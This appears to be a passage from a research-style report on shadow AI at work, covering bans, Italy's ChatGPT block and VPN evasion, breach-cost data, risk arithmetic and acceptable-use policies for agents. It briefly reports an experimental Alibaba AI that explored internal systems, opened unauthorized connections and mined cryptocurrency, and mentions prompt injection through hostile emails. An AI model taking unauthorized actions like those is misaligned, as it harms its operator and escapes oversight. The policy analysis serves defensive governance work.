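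- **Bans that follow heavy use.** Some employers ban AI because they have caught staff using it carelessly, as Samsung did. If such companies started with more use than others, the comparison understates what their bans achieved.
- **Private use.** Section's wording doesn't confine the 43% to use at work. An employee who plans holidays with ChatGPT on a personal phone has broken no rule.

These problems skew the figures in different directions, by unknown amounts. The figures are also old for a field that changes so quickly. Section's *85% of workers don't use AI for business value* reports that 55% of all knowledge workers use AI weekly, so a ban may be harder to live with now than it was in 2024.

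### The Danish data

The best evidence on workplace bans comes from a Danish survey reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). Denmark's national statistics office invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, to answer questions about chatbots. About 25,000 completed the survey in late 2024.

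The economists took more care to avoid a skewed sample than any of the commercial pollsters describe taking. They invited people listed in official registers, so they could compare respondents with those who ignored the survey. They also randomly varied the size of the prizes they offered for taking part. Bigger prizes persuaded more people to respond, but the additional respondents reported about the same chatbot use, which suggests that enthusiasts were not heavily overrepresented.

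Among workers in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot adoption under an employer ban was roughly one-third of the baseline rate. About 60% of the whole sample had used a chatbot for work, so the rate under a ban was probably around 20%. Only about 6% of workers said their employer prohibited chatbots.

This comparison makes bans look somewhat more effective than they are, because the baseline includes the 43% of workers whose employers actively encouraged chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the paper, provides a fairer baseline. Where employers had neither encouraged chatbots, nor provided one, nor offered training, 41% of workers had used one for work, compared with 93% where employers had done all three. A rate of 20% under a ban is about half of that 41%, so the Danish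 gap is larger than Section's.

Not all of the 20% were breaking a rule. The survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, which includes use before the ban began or in a previous job. Anyone who denied using one would lower the figure. Employers' reasons for a ban could also discourage chatbot use on their own. Humlum and Vestergaard note that bans persisted in jobs with sensitive data, such as financial advice, and in jobs that demand factual accuracy, such as law. Comparing people within an occupation removes some of this problem, but a lawyer at a firm with unusually secretive clients may have avoided chatbots even without a ban. In their revision, they call their comparisons between employers descriptive.

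Bans also seem to affect some people more than others. Women in the Danish survey used chatbots less than men in the same occupation, and about 80% of that gap remained where employers prohibited the tools. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment in which Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson asked Norwegian students what they would do in hypothetical situations. The gap between the sexes came largely from men who said they would keep using the tools despite an explicit ban. If employees behave like these students, the people most inclined to follow rules will stop using the tools under a ban while others continue.

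### Italy's national ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block at the end of the month. Because the ban was sudden, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment and compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept their access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study, followed about 8,000 software developers on GitHub. In the first two business days after the ban, Italian developers with a listed employer or other organization became about half as likely to publish a software release on a given day. The paper reports this as a fall in output of around 50%, but releases are rare, and these developers' other measures of activity showed no significant fall.

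Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper, including its 50% figure, with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer reported issues. Less experienced developers became more active for a couple of days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity, so the economic effect remains in dispute.

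The more relevant finding for employers is that more people looked for or used tools that could bypass the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor hides where a connection comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a statistical estimate of what would have happened there without the ban. Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on a relative index on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points higher over the working week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are harder for a firewall to spot, rose by about 9%.

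Some Italians clearly were quick to look for a way around the ban. But the 52 points don't measure the share of ChatGPT users who evaded it, because a search doesn't prove that anyone got through, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. *Beyond Code* adds that evasion weakens estimates of a ban's effect, because some of the Italians in the data could still use ChatGPT.

Italy's ChatGPT ban is only loosely comparable to a workplace ban. The authority acted against ChatGPT's provider, so Italians who used a VPN didn't risk punishment from a manager. Rival chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot still worked, so people had less need to evade the ban. On the other hand, many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own machines. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that evasion probably took place mainly on private devices and home networks, where an employer could least easily see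 it.

### What would settle the question

None of these studies follows the same employees from before their employer's ban until after it. A large company could run such a study by introducing a ban in some departments a few months before others. Suppose visits to chatbot sites fall by 80% in the first group and by 10% in the departments without a ban yet. The ban would account for a drop of about 70 percentage points in visible use. The company couldn't tell from network logs how much of that use moved to personal phones, so it would also need to ask employees, in a way that protects them from punishment.

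A company can estimate how many employees still use banned AI tools with a list experiment. It gives half of its staff a list of four harmless activities and asks only how many they did last week. The other half get the same list with a fifth item, such as "used an AI tool that the company prohibits". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of staff used a prohibited tool, and nobody has had to admit it individually. The method needs many respondents to give a precise estimate, but it addresses the denial that makes the Section and Danish results hard to interpret.

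### Why people break security rules

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that each person has a limited amount of effort to put into security for the employer's benefit. Every password change and blocked website uses some of it up, and once it is gone, people start to skip the rules they find most burdensome.

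Employees can lose a lot of time by obeying a ban on AI. More than half of the AI users in TrustedTech's survey said the tools saved them at least three hours a week, and giving that up is a much bigger sacrifice than typing a longer password. Someone who finds chatbots useless gives up almost nothing, which may explain why most employees can follow a ban in one department and ignore it in the next.

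Many people who break a rule still care about its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found staff who took security seriously but thought they couldn't do their jobs while following the official policy, so they devised their own precautions. Such an employee might delete a client's name from a contract before pasting it into a chatbot. The rest of the contract may still identify the client, but the employee doesn't feel like a rule-breaker.

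Employees also justify breaking rules to themselves. In their 2010 paper *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance gave employees written scenarios in which someone breaks a security policy and asked how likely they would be to do the same. They also measured how far the employees accepted excuses such as "nobody was harmed", "I had no choice" or "the people who made this rule are no better". Employees who accepted such excuses more readily were more likely to say they would break the rule. Once the researchers accounted for the excuses, the threat of punishment added little to the prediction. The study measured stated intentions, so the result may not carry over fully to what people do.

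Recent AI surveys found beliefs that employees could use to excuse ignoring a ban. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, and 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their own jobs better than the team in charge of it. If TrustedTech's figures on decision-makers are even roughly right, staff have reason to suspect a double standard. An employer that wants staff to obey a ban should first make sure that its executives obey it.

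The most common reasons decision-makers gave in TrustedTech's survey for using unapproved AI tools were limited access to approved ones (29%) and the greater efficiency of unapproved ones (28%), but 24% worried that their organization would see how often they used AI, and 23% feared that using it would raise doubts about their abilities. In Microsoft's survey, more than 40% of those who used unapproved tools did so because they already used them in their private lives (Euronews, 2025). Providing an approved tool addresses some of these reasons, but it does little for managers who want to hide their use of AI.

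### Whether agents are different

None of the headline results counts agents separately. TrustedTech's examples of unapproved AI are products such as consumer chatbots and writing tools, and PagerDuty's examples of public tools are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some respondents in 2026 may have had agents in mind, since several of these products can now act as agents, but nobody knows how many. The Danish and Italian studies cover only chatbots. An employer therefore has no good estimate of how many staff would keep using an agent such as OpenClaw after a ban.

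Employees have more reason to defy a ban on agents than a ban on chatbots, because an agent that clears an inbox every morning saves more effort than a chatbot that drafts one reply. But setting up an agent takes some skill and a willingness to hand over passwords, while anyone can open a chatbot in a few seconds. Fewer people are therefore probably tempted to defy a ban on agents, and those who are may be more determined and more technically able.

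Chatbot use is easy to hide. An employee can read a document on the office screen, describe it to ChatGPT on a personal phone and type the answer back in, and no company system records anything unusual. Use on company systems can also be hard to spot. Butler cites the software company Zylo's point that unsanctioned AI often runs inside platforms the employer has already approved, where ordinary network monitoring may miss it.

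An agent usually leaves more traces, because it needs access to work systems to be useful for work. The employer can search for the program and for its links to work accounts. The agent's activity may also reveal it, for instance if it opens 300 messages in a minute or works steadily at four in the morning.

An agent is hard to detect when it runs on a home computer and uses the employee's own logged-in browser at a human pace. The company's records then show the employee reading and sending mail, and may contain no sign that software did it.

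Employees may hide their unapproved AI use less well than they think. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of those who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning, and 53% said they had received informal feedback. These figures suggest that many managers know about unapproved use and deal with it case by case. According to a September 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers to aim to reduce unsanctioned AI rather than eliminate it, because no organization can block connections to every possible tool. It also advises them to make staff feel able to talk openly about the tools they want to use.

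## Whether unsanctioned use is riskier and approved tools reduce it

Consultants and security companies often tell employers to provide an approved AI tool instead of banning AI. This advice assumes that unapproved use does more harm than approved use, and that providing an approved tool reduces unapproved use. Either could be true without the other. Staff might all switch to a company chatbot that exposes just as much data, or they might ignore a much safer one. The evidence for both assumptions is limited, and nearly all of it is about chatbots.

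DNV, a risk management company, makes the usual argument that refusing to approve a tool only removes the employer's ability to monitor its use, and that the only effective remedy is to bring hidden use into the open. It cites an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. These figures suggest that personal use is widespread, but they don't measure how much harm it does or whether personal use fell at the companies that bought a subscription.

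### What the $670,000 figure measures

The best-known estimate of the harm, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, is that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and estimated what each breach had cost in detection, notification, response and lost business. The $670,000 is the difference between the average cost at organizations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and the average at those with little or none ($4.07 million).

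The two groups probably differ in other ways that affect the cost of a breach, and location alone could produce a gap of this size. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and, going by IBM's figures for each country, about $3.7 million elsewhere. If American organizations made up 16% of the group with a lot of shadow AI and 6% of the other group, the first group's average would be about $650,000 higher even if shadow AI did no harm.

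Weak security is another possible explanation. Organizations with a serious shortage of security skills had average breach costs of $5.22 million, compared with $3.65 million for the rest. An understaffed security team is also less likely to notice unapproved AI, so the cost attributed to shadow AI may partly reflect the skills shortage. IBM acknowledges that it left organizational characteristics out of its analysis and can't tell how much they would explain. It also warns that its sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

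The same report contains a much smaller estimate. When IBM compared 30 factors individually with the average breach, shadow AI raised the cost by about $200,000 and "adoption of AI tools" raised it by about $194,000. If the second category mostly covers AI that the employer knows about, hidden use raises the cost of a breach only slightly more than known use does.

IBM studied only organizations that had already suffered a breach, so its figures can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. They also leave out breaches of fewer than 2,960 records. That would exclude an employee pasting one client's contract into a chatbot, which is probably a more typical accident.

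The figures also don't measure risk per user. About 20% of the organizations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and 13% reported a breach through their own AI models or applications. If shadow AI had twice as many users as approved AI, approved use would have the higher rate of incidents per user, because 13 ÷ 1 is more than 20 ÷ 2.

Some details do fit the idea that hidden use makes a breach worse. Breaches involving shadow AI exposed customers' personal data in 65% of cases, compared with 53% of all breaches. They took 247 days to find and contain, six more than average. However, companies' own security teams discovered 57% of them, compared with 50% of breaches in general, which is surprising if the main problem is that nobody can see them. (Breaches that nobody ever discovered are missing from both figures.)

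### The 2026 update

*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and that their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average for all breaches at $4.99 million. Breaches involving shadow AI therefore cost $400,000 more than average, about twice the previous year's gap.

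That comparison understates the difference because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches. If they made up 43% of the breaches studied, the remaining 57% cost about $4.69 million on average, a gap of $700,000. This is close to the earlier gap of $670,000, but the new figure compares different groups and has the same weaknesses. Part of the rise from 20% to 43% may come from investigators checking for AI more often.

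Neither Baker Donelson nor IBM's press release gives a new comparison of organizations with high and low levels of shadow AI. In September, Adebayo (2026) repeated the old figure in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* as an amount that shadow AI had "added" to breach costs. That wording treats a difference between the two groups as an effect of shadow AI.

The 2026 data also give reason to doubt that a company's own AI is always safer. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* puts the average cost of a prompt injection attack on an organization's AI at $5.89 million. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. Both are higher than the average for shadow AI, but they were the two most expensive types of attack on AI systems, so a typical one probably costs less. Among organizations that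 reported an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper controls on who and what could access it.

### Samsung's leaks followed permission

DNV uses Samsung's 2023 source-code leaks to illustrate the danger of shadow AI. But according to Korean press reports at the time, the leaks came within weeks of Samsung's chip division lifting a ban on ChatGPT. If those reports are right, the engineers were using a tool their employer had just allowed, and the case is poor evidence that bans cause leaks.

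Samsung had changed its rule to permit ChatGPT, but staff still used the public version because the business version had not come out yet. Its experience shows that permission alone leaves the original danger in place and may expose more people to it. One company's experience can't show whether banning or permitting AI generally does more harm.

"Approved" can mean different things. One employer might only tell staff that they may use ChatGPT, while another might give them company accounts, negotiate how long the provider keeps their data, record what they send and block confidential files. Only an employer that takes such extra steps has much reason to expect a lower risk per user.

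Even employees who sign in to an AI tool with a work email address may not be using a company licence. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai bought. About 53% of the workplace AI conversations in the data used a corporate identity, but 14.4% of those ran on a personal subscription, which leaves about 45% of all conversations under a business licence.

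### What employees say about approved tools

In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees at British and American organizations with more than 500 staff for BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft. Of those surveyed, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company had approved none. An employer that approves no AI tools therefore gives people a reason to ignore its rules. But BlackFog's press release gives no comparable figure for employees who have an approved tool, so it doesn't show how many people would change their minds if their employer approved one.

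Other answers in the same survey suggest that some employees wouldn't switch to approved tools. 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Those people may keep using a public chatbot if the company's version is slower or less capable. The survey also found that 34% of respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved, so even when an employer approves the product its staff prefer, some may still use it outside the company's accounts.

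In December 2025 and January 2026, Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools, and 31% said it provided no training. Between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside the IT department's oversight.

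Gaps in tools and training could plausibly "drive unsanctioned use", as Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* says, but the published figures don't show that they do. To test this, Lenovo would have to compare hidden use between employees with tools and training and those without. The two groups of roughly a fifth could be mostly different people.

The Lenovo survey helps explain why employees might not use an approved tool. About 23% of employees doubted that employer-provided AI always gave reliable information, and 17% did not believe it protected their privacy. Of the employees who received training, 42% called it ineffective. An employee who worries that a manager will read every question has a reason to keep using a personal account, even if the company's tool is good.

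### What usage logs show

Traffic logs can record AI use that people hide from pollsters. The largest published comparison comes from Netskope, a security company whose software monitors its customers' internet traffic. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organization rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

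The number of AI users in the average organization tripled over the same period, so this may be a smaller move away from hidden use than it looks. The table applies Netskope's percentages to an organization that went from 100 AI users to 300. It is only a rough guide, since Netskope may have averaged the percentages and the growth differently.

| Accounts used | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change in number of users |
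|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 74 to 114 |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 4 to 27 |
| Company-managed only | 21% | 53% | 21 to 159 |

In this example, the number of people with a personal account rises from 78 to 141, even though their share falls. The original users may not have switched. Most of the change could come from new users who started with a company account, which fits PagerDuty's finding that 40% of people who used AI for work began after their employer introduced or approved a tool.

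But personal use might have grown faster without the company accounts. Only about 15% of people with a managed account in October 2025 also used a personal one (9 ÷ 62). This is encouraging, although some of the others had probably never used a personal account, and Netskope couldn't see what they did on their own phones. In Europe the overlap was larger, at about 21% (15 ÷ 72). According to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, Netskope found that personal use there fell from 79% to 43% and managed use rose from 28% to 72%, but the share of people who switched between the two rose from 7% to 15%. Netskope takes this switching as a sign that company tools still lack features or convenience employees want.

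A more recent Netskope report, covered in IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double*, found that 30% of AI users use only personal apps. The 2025 figures imply 38%, so the share may still be falling if Netskope measured it the same way. Akamai reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations used personal identities. This matches Netskope's 47% only by coincidence, because Netskope counted people and LayerX counted conversations.

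The product also affects which account people use. In the LayerX data, more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations took place through personal accounts, compared with about 9% for Microsoft 365 Copilot and 2% for Gemini Enterprise. Microsoft and Google sell those two products to organizations, so we would expect most people to use them through work accounts. The figures don't show whether the people who used Copilot or Gemini also used ChatGPT.

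Netskope found that detected incidents of employees sending sensitive data to AI apps against company policy doubled while the number of users tripled. Incidents per user therefore fell by about a third as managed accounts became more common. Company accounts may have made people more careful, but new users may also have used AI less or for more trivial tasks. Half of the organizations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps, so many incidents probably went undetected.

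Employers can also combine approved tools with bans, for example by approving one chatbot and blocking its riskiest rivals. Netskope found that 90% of organizations blocked some AI apps. It calls these blocks very effective because the average organization went from using six apps to eight, while the number of apps Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because few employees would have tried most of those 1,600 apps anyway.

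### Measuring an approved tool's effect

None of Netskope's figures track the same employees before and after an approved tool's launch. An employer can do this itself if it hands out licences in batches. Suppose 1,000 employees want a licence, and the employer picks 500 at random to get one in January while the rest wait until April. By March, the number with personal accounts has fallen from 300 to 150 in the first group and from 300 to 270 in the second. The licences would account for a fall of about 120 users, or 40% of the first group's original 300. The employer could then compare sensitive uploads in the two groups to see whether harm fell as well.

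A vendor that advertises a percentage fall in hidden use should be able to describe a comparison like this. Without one, the fall could be due to a new block, a change in what the software detects or people switching to their phones. Many employers would first have to improve their monitoring, since 88% of respondents to an AI security survey by Netskope (2026) could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones.

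### A break-even calculation

An employer can still work out how well an approved tool would have to perform to be better than a ban. A simple way to compare the options is to estimate the total risk per 100 staff:

total risk = (hidden users × risk per hidden user) + (approved users × risk per approved user)

"Hidden" here covers all unsanctioned use, including use that no policy forbids. Risk means the expected harm from one user over a year, and one unit equals the risk from an employee who uses AI at a company with no policy. Section's survey figures give a total risk of 64 units with no policy and 43 under a ban, if each remaining user is as risky as before.

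A ban might make each remaining user riskier. Someone who used to open a chatbot on a monitored work laptop may instead photograph the screen with a personal phone, and someone who uploads the wrong file may be afraid to report it. The ban still lowers total risk unless the risk per user rises to more than 1.49 times its former level (64 ÷ 43). With the rough Danish rates, 41% without employer encouragement and 20% under a ban, the threshold would be about 2. IBM's figures don't show whether the real increase exceeds these thresholds, because they count forbidden use and unreviewed use together as shadow AI.

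Now suppose the employer provides an approved tool. Twenty hidden users remain, and 70 people use the approved tool, many of whom didn't use AI before. The table shows the result for two levels of risk per approved user.

| Policy | Users per 100 staff | Risk per user | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 64 (survey) | 1 (the unit) | 64 |
| Ban | 43 (survey) | 1 (assumed) | 43 |
| Ban that makes hidden use riskier | 43 (survey) | 1.5 (assumed) | 64.5 |
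| Approved tool with good controls | 20 hidden, 70 approved (assumed) | 1 hidden, 0.2 approved (assumed) | 34 |
| Approved tool with weaker controls | 20 hidden, 70 approved (assumed) | 1 hidden, 0.5 approved (assumed) | 55 |

If an approved user carries a fifth of the normal risk, total risk is 34 with the approved tool and 43 with the ban. If an approved user carries half the normal risk, the total with the tool rises to 55, which is worse than the ban even though the tool has removed more than half of the hidden users. The tool is safer than this ban only if an approved user carries less than about 0.33 of the normal risk, because (43 − 20) ÷ 70 = 0.33, and safer than having no policy if that figure is below about 0.63.

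The ranking also depends on how many people switch. With a risk of 0.2 per approved user, the approved tool carries more total risk than the ban if it leaves more than 29 hidden users. The people who don't switch may also be unusually risky. Netskope found that in the average organization, 3% of AI users committed all the data policy violations detected in a month. If the 20 remaining hidden users include most of those people, their average risk could be 1.5, which would raise the total risk from 34 to 44, slightly worse than the ban.

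Only the 64 and the 43 come from data, and they describe different companies rather than the same company before and after a ban. The other inputs are assumptions, and small changes to them reverse the result. An employer that repeats the calculation should replace these assumptions with its own measurements where it can. Where it can't, it should check whether its decision would stay the same under a pessimistic guess.

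The totals leave out the benefits of AI. In the example, 90 people use AI when there is an approved tool and 43 use it under the ban. An employer might reasonably accept a total risk of 55 instead of 43 if the extra 47 users save enough time, but a hospital whose main concern is patient records might not.

### Why the case is weaker for immature agents

Much of the danger of a chatbot comes from where employees' data goes. A company account with a good contract addresses that risk, but the contract doesn't stop an agent from taking harmful actions.

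Suppose an employee secretly runs OpenClaw on a work mailbox, and the employer offers an approved inbox agent instead. The IT department can see the approved agent's activity, limit its access and shut it down, but a hostile email can still carry a prompt injection, and the agent can still delete the wrong messages. Without knowing how often these failures happen, nobody can tell whether the agent's risk is 0.2 or 0.9. At 0.9, the total in the example would be 83 (20 + 70 × 0.9), which is worse than having no policy. The example's user numbers come from data on chatbot use or from assumptions, so the calculation only illustrates how an immature approved agent could keep much of the risk it was meant to remove.

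An approved agent may also have more authority than the hidden one it replaces. An employee's private agent can usually reach only what that employee can reach, while the company may connect its own agent to shared files, customer records and the payment system. If 70 people use the same approved agent, one bad update or successful attack method could also affect all of them on the same day. But the employer can fix or disable that agent for all 70 at once, which it can't do for agents it doesn't know about.

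Netskope's data already show a risk in connected tools. According to IDM, the average organization went from 12 to 31 cases a week in which an AI service returned information that the user or agent had no right to see. Netskope linked the rise to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models and agents to outside data and tools. Use of the protocol was growing quickly, so the rate per connection may not have risen. Employees sending sensitive data to AI apps still caused almost ten times as many alerts.

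Approval of a product doesn't always cover what employees connect it to. In BlackFog's survey, 51% said they had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without IT approval. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring hidden agents, though many of the connections may be harmless, such as a meeting assistant that reads a calendar. Adebayo says an employee can make such a connection by clicking "Allow" on a permission screen, and warns that some agents keep running after their creators have left. An employer that approves an AI tool therefore also has to approve each connection or limit which ones staff can make.

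The employer can reduce the risk per approved user by giving the agent less authority, but this may also make it less attractive. Suppose an inbox agent that only drafts replies has a risk of 0.2 per user, attracts 40 users and leaves 35 hidden users. The total risk is 43, the same as under the ban. An agent that also sends mail might have a risk of 0.5 per user, attract 70 users and leave only 20 hidden users, for a total of 55. In this invented case, the second agent leaves fewer people using hidden tools but is worse for security overall.

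## Writing an acceptable-use policy for agents

An employer that permits an agent has to tell staff what they may do with it, usually in an acceptable-use policy, which sets out the tools staff may use, with which data and for what purposes. Rules written for chatbots mostly limit what people paste in, and some organizations have begun to replace those rules. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), for example, replaced a 2024 guideline on generative AI and added guidance on agents and a list of permitted and unauthorized uses.

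### Why a chatbot policy is not enough

Thomson Reuters advises government agencies to define which tools they approve, which data staff may enter and who reviews the output before anyone uses it. Those rules cover most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. But when an employee connects an agent to a mailbox, the agent fetches the data itself and may send its output before anyone reviews it.

Voyager Technologies' *AI Tools Usage Policy* covers both ordinary AI tools and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its list of acceptable uses requires staff to check AI-generated content, keep confidential data out of tools not approved for it and avoid personal accounts. Nothing on the list prevents an employee from letting Claude Code delete a folder of client work.

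General IT policies leave a different gap. GitLab, which makes software for developers, forbids staff to share their credentials "with others" or let others use their accounts. Its policy doesn't mention AI agents, so an employee has to guess whether an agent is one of those "others". If it is, almost any agent that runs under an employee's login breaks the rule. If it isn't, OpenClaw might count as freeware, which GitLab generally lets individuals install. GitLab does restrict browser extensions and apps that connect to Google Workspace.

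A policy also has to limit what an agent may do after it logs in, because a rule about logins would not be enough even if it clearly covered agents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists "unapproved actions despite valid credentials" among the risks of agents. It describes an experimental AI system at Alibaba that, without an outside attacker, explored internal systems, opened unauthorized network connections and began mining cryptocurrency in March 2026.

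### Three policies that name agents

A company, a university IT team and a state university have each published rules that deal directly with agents. Convictional's *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025) applies to everyone at the software company. It lists newer tools, so the company has evidently updated it since. The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI Usage Policy*, last reviewed in October 2026, applies to one software development group in the university's IT service. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory from June 2026, is the closest of the three to a public body's policy.

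| | Convictional | University of Cambridge | University of Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents allowed | Claude Code, Claude Cowork and several coding tools; self-built agents if a person approves their write actions | Claude Code and GitLab Duo for project work, on university accounts only | Microsoft Copilot Studio is "recommended"; custom agents should go through IT review |
| Main prohibitions | Acting as the employee without approval of each action; write access to private messages or personal email | Access to real passwords and keys | Controlling logged-in sessions in clinical, HR, finance or research systems |
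| Where it is vague | Staff should "be conservative" with permissions when they experiment | Add-on servers must be "trusted" | Whether staff may use agents other than Copilot Studio |

Cambridge's rules are the most precise, probably because they cover one kind of work. Kansas's policy has to cover nurses, lecturers and accountants. It gives Claude Code as an example of an agent that controls a computer, and it tells staff to use approved tools. But it only calls Copilot Studio "recommended", so staff can't tell whether they may use Claude Code instead.

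The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* is even vaguer. It lists "Using Agentic AI" under the heading "Prohibited or High-Risk Use", which a cautious employee will read as a ban and a keen one as permission to proceed carefully.

### Agents, add-ons and accounts

A list of approved agents is easy to follow but soon goes out of date, while a definition of "agent" lasts longer but has to be interpreted by staff. Kansas applies its advisory to any AI system that can reach university networks, view the screen or act for the user, so it also covers the agent modes inside ordinary chatbots. An employer can combine the two approaches by forbidding every tool that meets the definition unless it is on the approved list.

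Approving an agent shouldn't mean approving every add-on, as the malicious skills on ClawHub showed. Cambridge limits developers to "trusted" Model Context Protocol servers, such as those from a large organization or an open-source community "that offers some assurances". Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a popular volunteer project qualifies. The World Economic Forum's clearer method is to list each connection with its scope and the conditions for revoking it.

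The policy also has to specify whose account the agent uses. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* explains that an agent running under an employee's account may be able to open anything the employee can, unless technical controls limit it. If the agent has its own account, the employer can give it narrower access and see in the records which actions the agent took. Small firms may be tempted to skip separate accounts because someone has to create and maintain them.

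Under GitLab's handbook page *Claude*, the company centrally manages access for programs that connect directly to Anthropic's models. Staff don't create their own access tokens; the company issues each one to a named person or application. Managed applications use service accounts that don't belong to any individual.

Cambridge tells developers to treat any credential an agent can reach as disclosed. Some sandboxes hide a key from the agent by storing it outside the sandbox and adding it to the agent's outgoing requests. Cambridge still counts this as access, because the agent can do everything the key allows. If an agent needs credentials to run a test, developers must give it fake ones or ones that give access only to invented or public data.

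### Data and actions

Many employers already sort their data by sensitivity, and an agent policy can use the same classes. GitLab, for example, authorizes Claude for data up to its Orange class and reminds staff not to paste in Red data. A policy for agents also has to cover where the agent may look, since one mailbox can hold both a lunch invitation and a list of salaries. Giving the agent the employee's own permissions doesn't solve this, because they may include data the agent isn't allowed to see.

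Rules that make sense separately can also conflict. Convictional bars agents from channels where they could send messages as the employee, which seems to allow an agent that only reads work email. But Convictional also forbids sharing customers' personal data with outside AI services without explicit approval, and customers' emails contain a lot of personal data. An employee could easily notice the first rule and miss the second.

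The World Economic Forum recommends separate lists of what an agent may do freely, what it may do under conditions and what it may never do. Software can enforce such lists. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a control that sorts an agent's tools into those that read, write or delete, and lets administrators choose whether to always allow a tool, always ask the user or always deny it. A policy is easier to enforce if it uses the same categories as the software, though "write" could include both labelling a message and paying an invoice.

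If every action needs a person's approval, reviewers will soon stop reading the requests. The World Economic Forum therefore suggests concentrating review on consequential actions, rotating reviewers and regularly testing them with cases where the right answer is known.

### Responsibility, logs and personal devices

Convictional tells staff, "You are responsible for everything an agent does on your behalf." Vermont likewise treats an agent's actions as the user's own, and Cambridge requires the person who ran an agent to review its changes before asking a colleague to review them. Holding users responsible stops them from blaming the software for work they never checked, but it is less fair when the employer supplied the agent and the employee couldn't have seen its flaw, such as a weakness to prompt injection. A better clause holds employees responsible for the tasks they set and the actions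 they approve, and a named owner responsible for the agent's permissions and known flaws.

Accountability requires records. Mishcon de Reya warns that badly managed agents may process regulated data without logging it. The policy should state what the employer records, who may read it and for how long. A log that copies every email in full becomes another store of sensitive data, so an inbox agent's log may need to include only which messages the agent opened, what it did and who approved its actions.

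CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert*, an emergency ban on OpenClaw, has the best wording on personal devices. It barred staff from installing the agent on company devices, connecting a personal device running it to company networks or apps, or letting it have any company data. The last rule expressly covers browser sessions where the employee is signed in to company services, so it applies even to an agent on a home computer, which a ban limited to office laptops would miss. A permanent clause should apply the same three rules to any agent the employer hasn't approved.

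CloudOne Digital also told anyone who had used OpenClaw, "even briefly", to disconnect it and notify IT so that the company could replace exposed passwords. Convictional asks staff to stop the agent, write down what happened and email the compliance team within 24 hours. Unlike CloudOne Digital, it promises that nobody will be penalized for reporting an incident in good faith.

Even Convictional's promise to protect employees who report incidents leaves unclear whether they can be punished for using the forbidden agent that caused one. The employee who used the agent knows which passwords to replace, so the company has more to gain from the report than from the punishment. The clause should say that employees won't be disciplined for honest mistakes they report promptly, and name the exceptions, such as stealing data.

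### Open discussion and strict enforcement

In a blog post on 7 September 2026, *The hidden risks of shadow AI*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended open discussion with staff over trying to eliminate hidden use, because it expects hidden use to persist. ITPro quotes its view that cheaper and more widely available AI will reinforce the trend. David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, also wants employers to set clear limits on secure use, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

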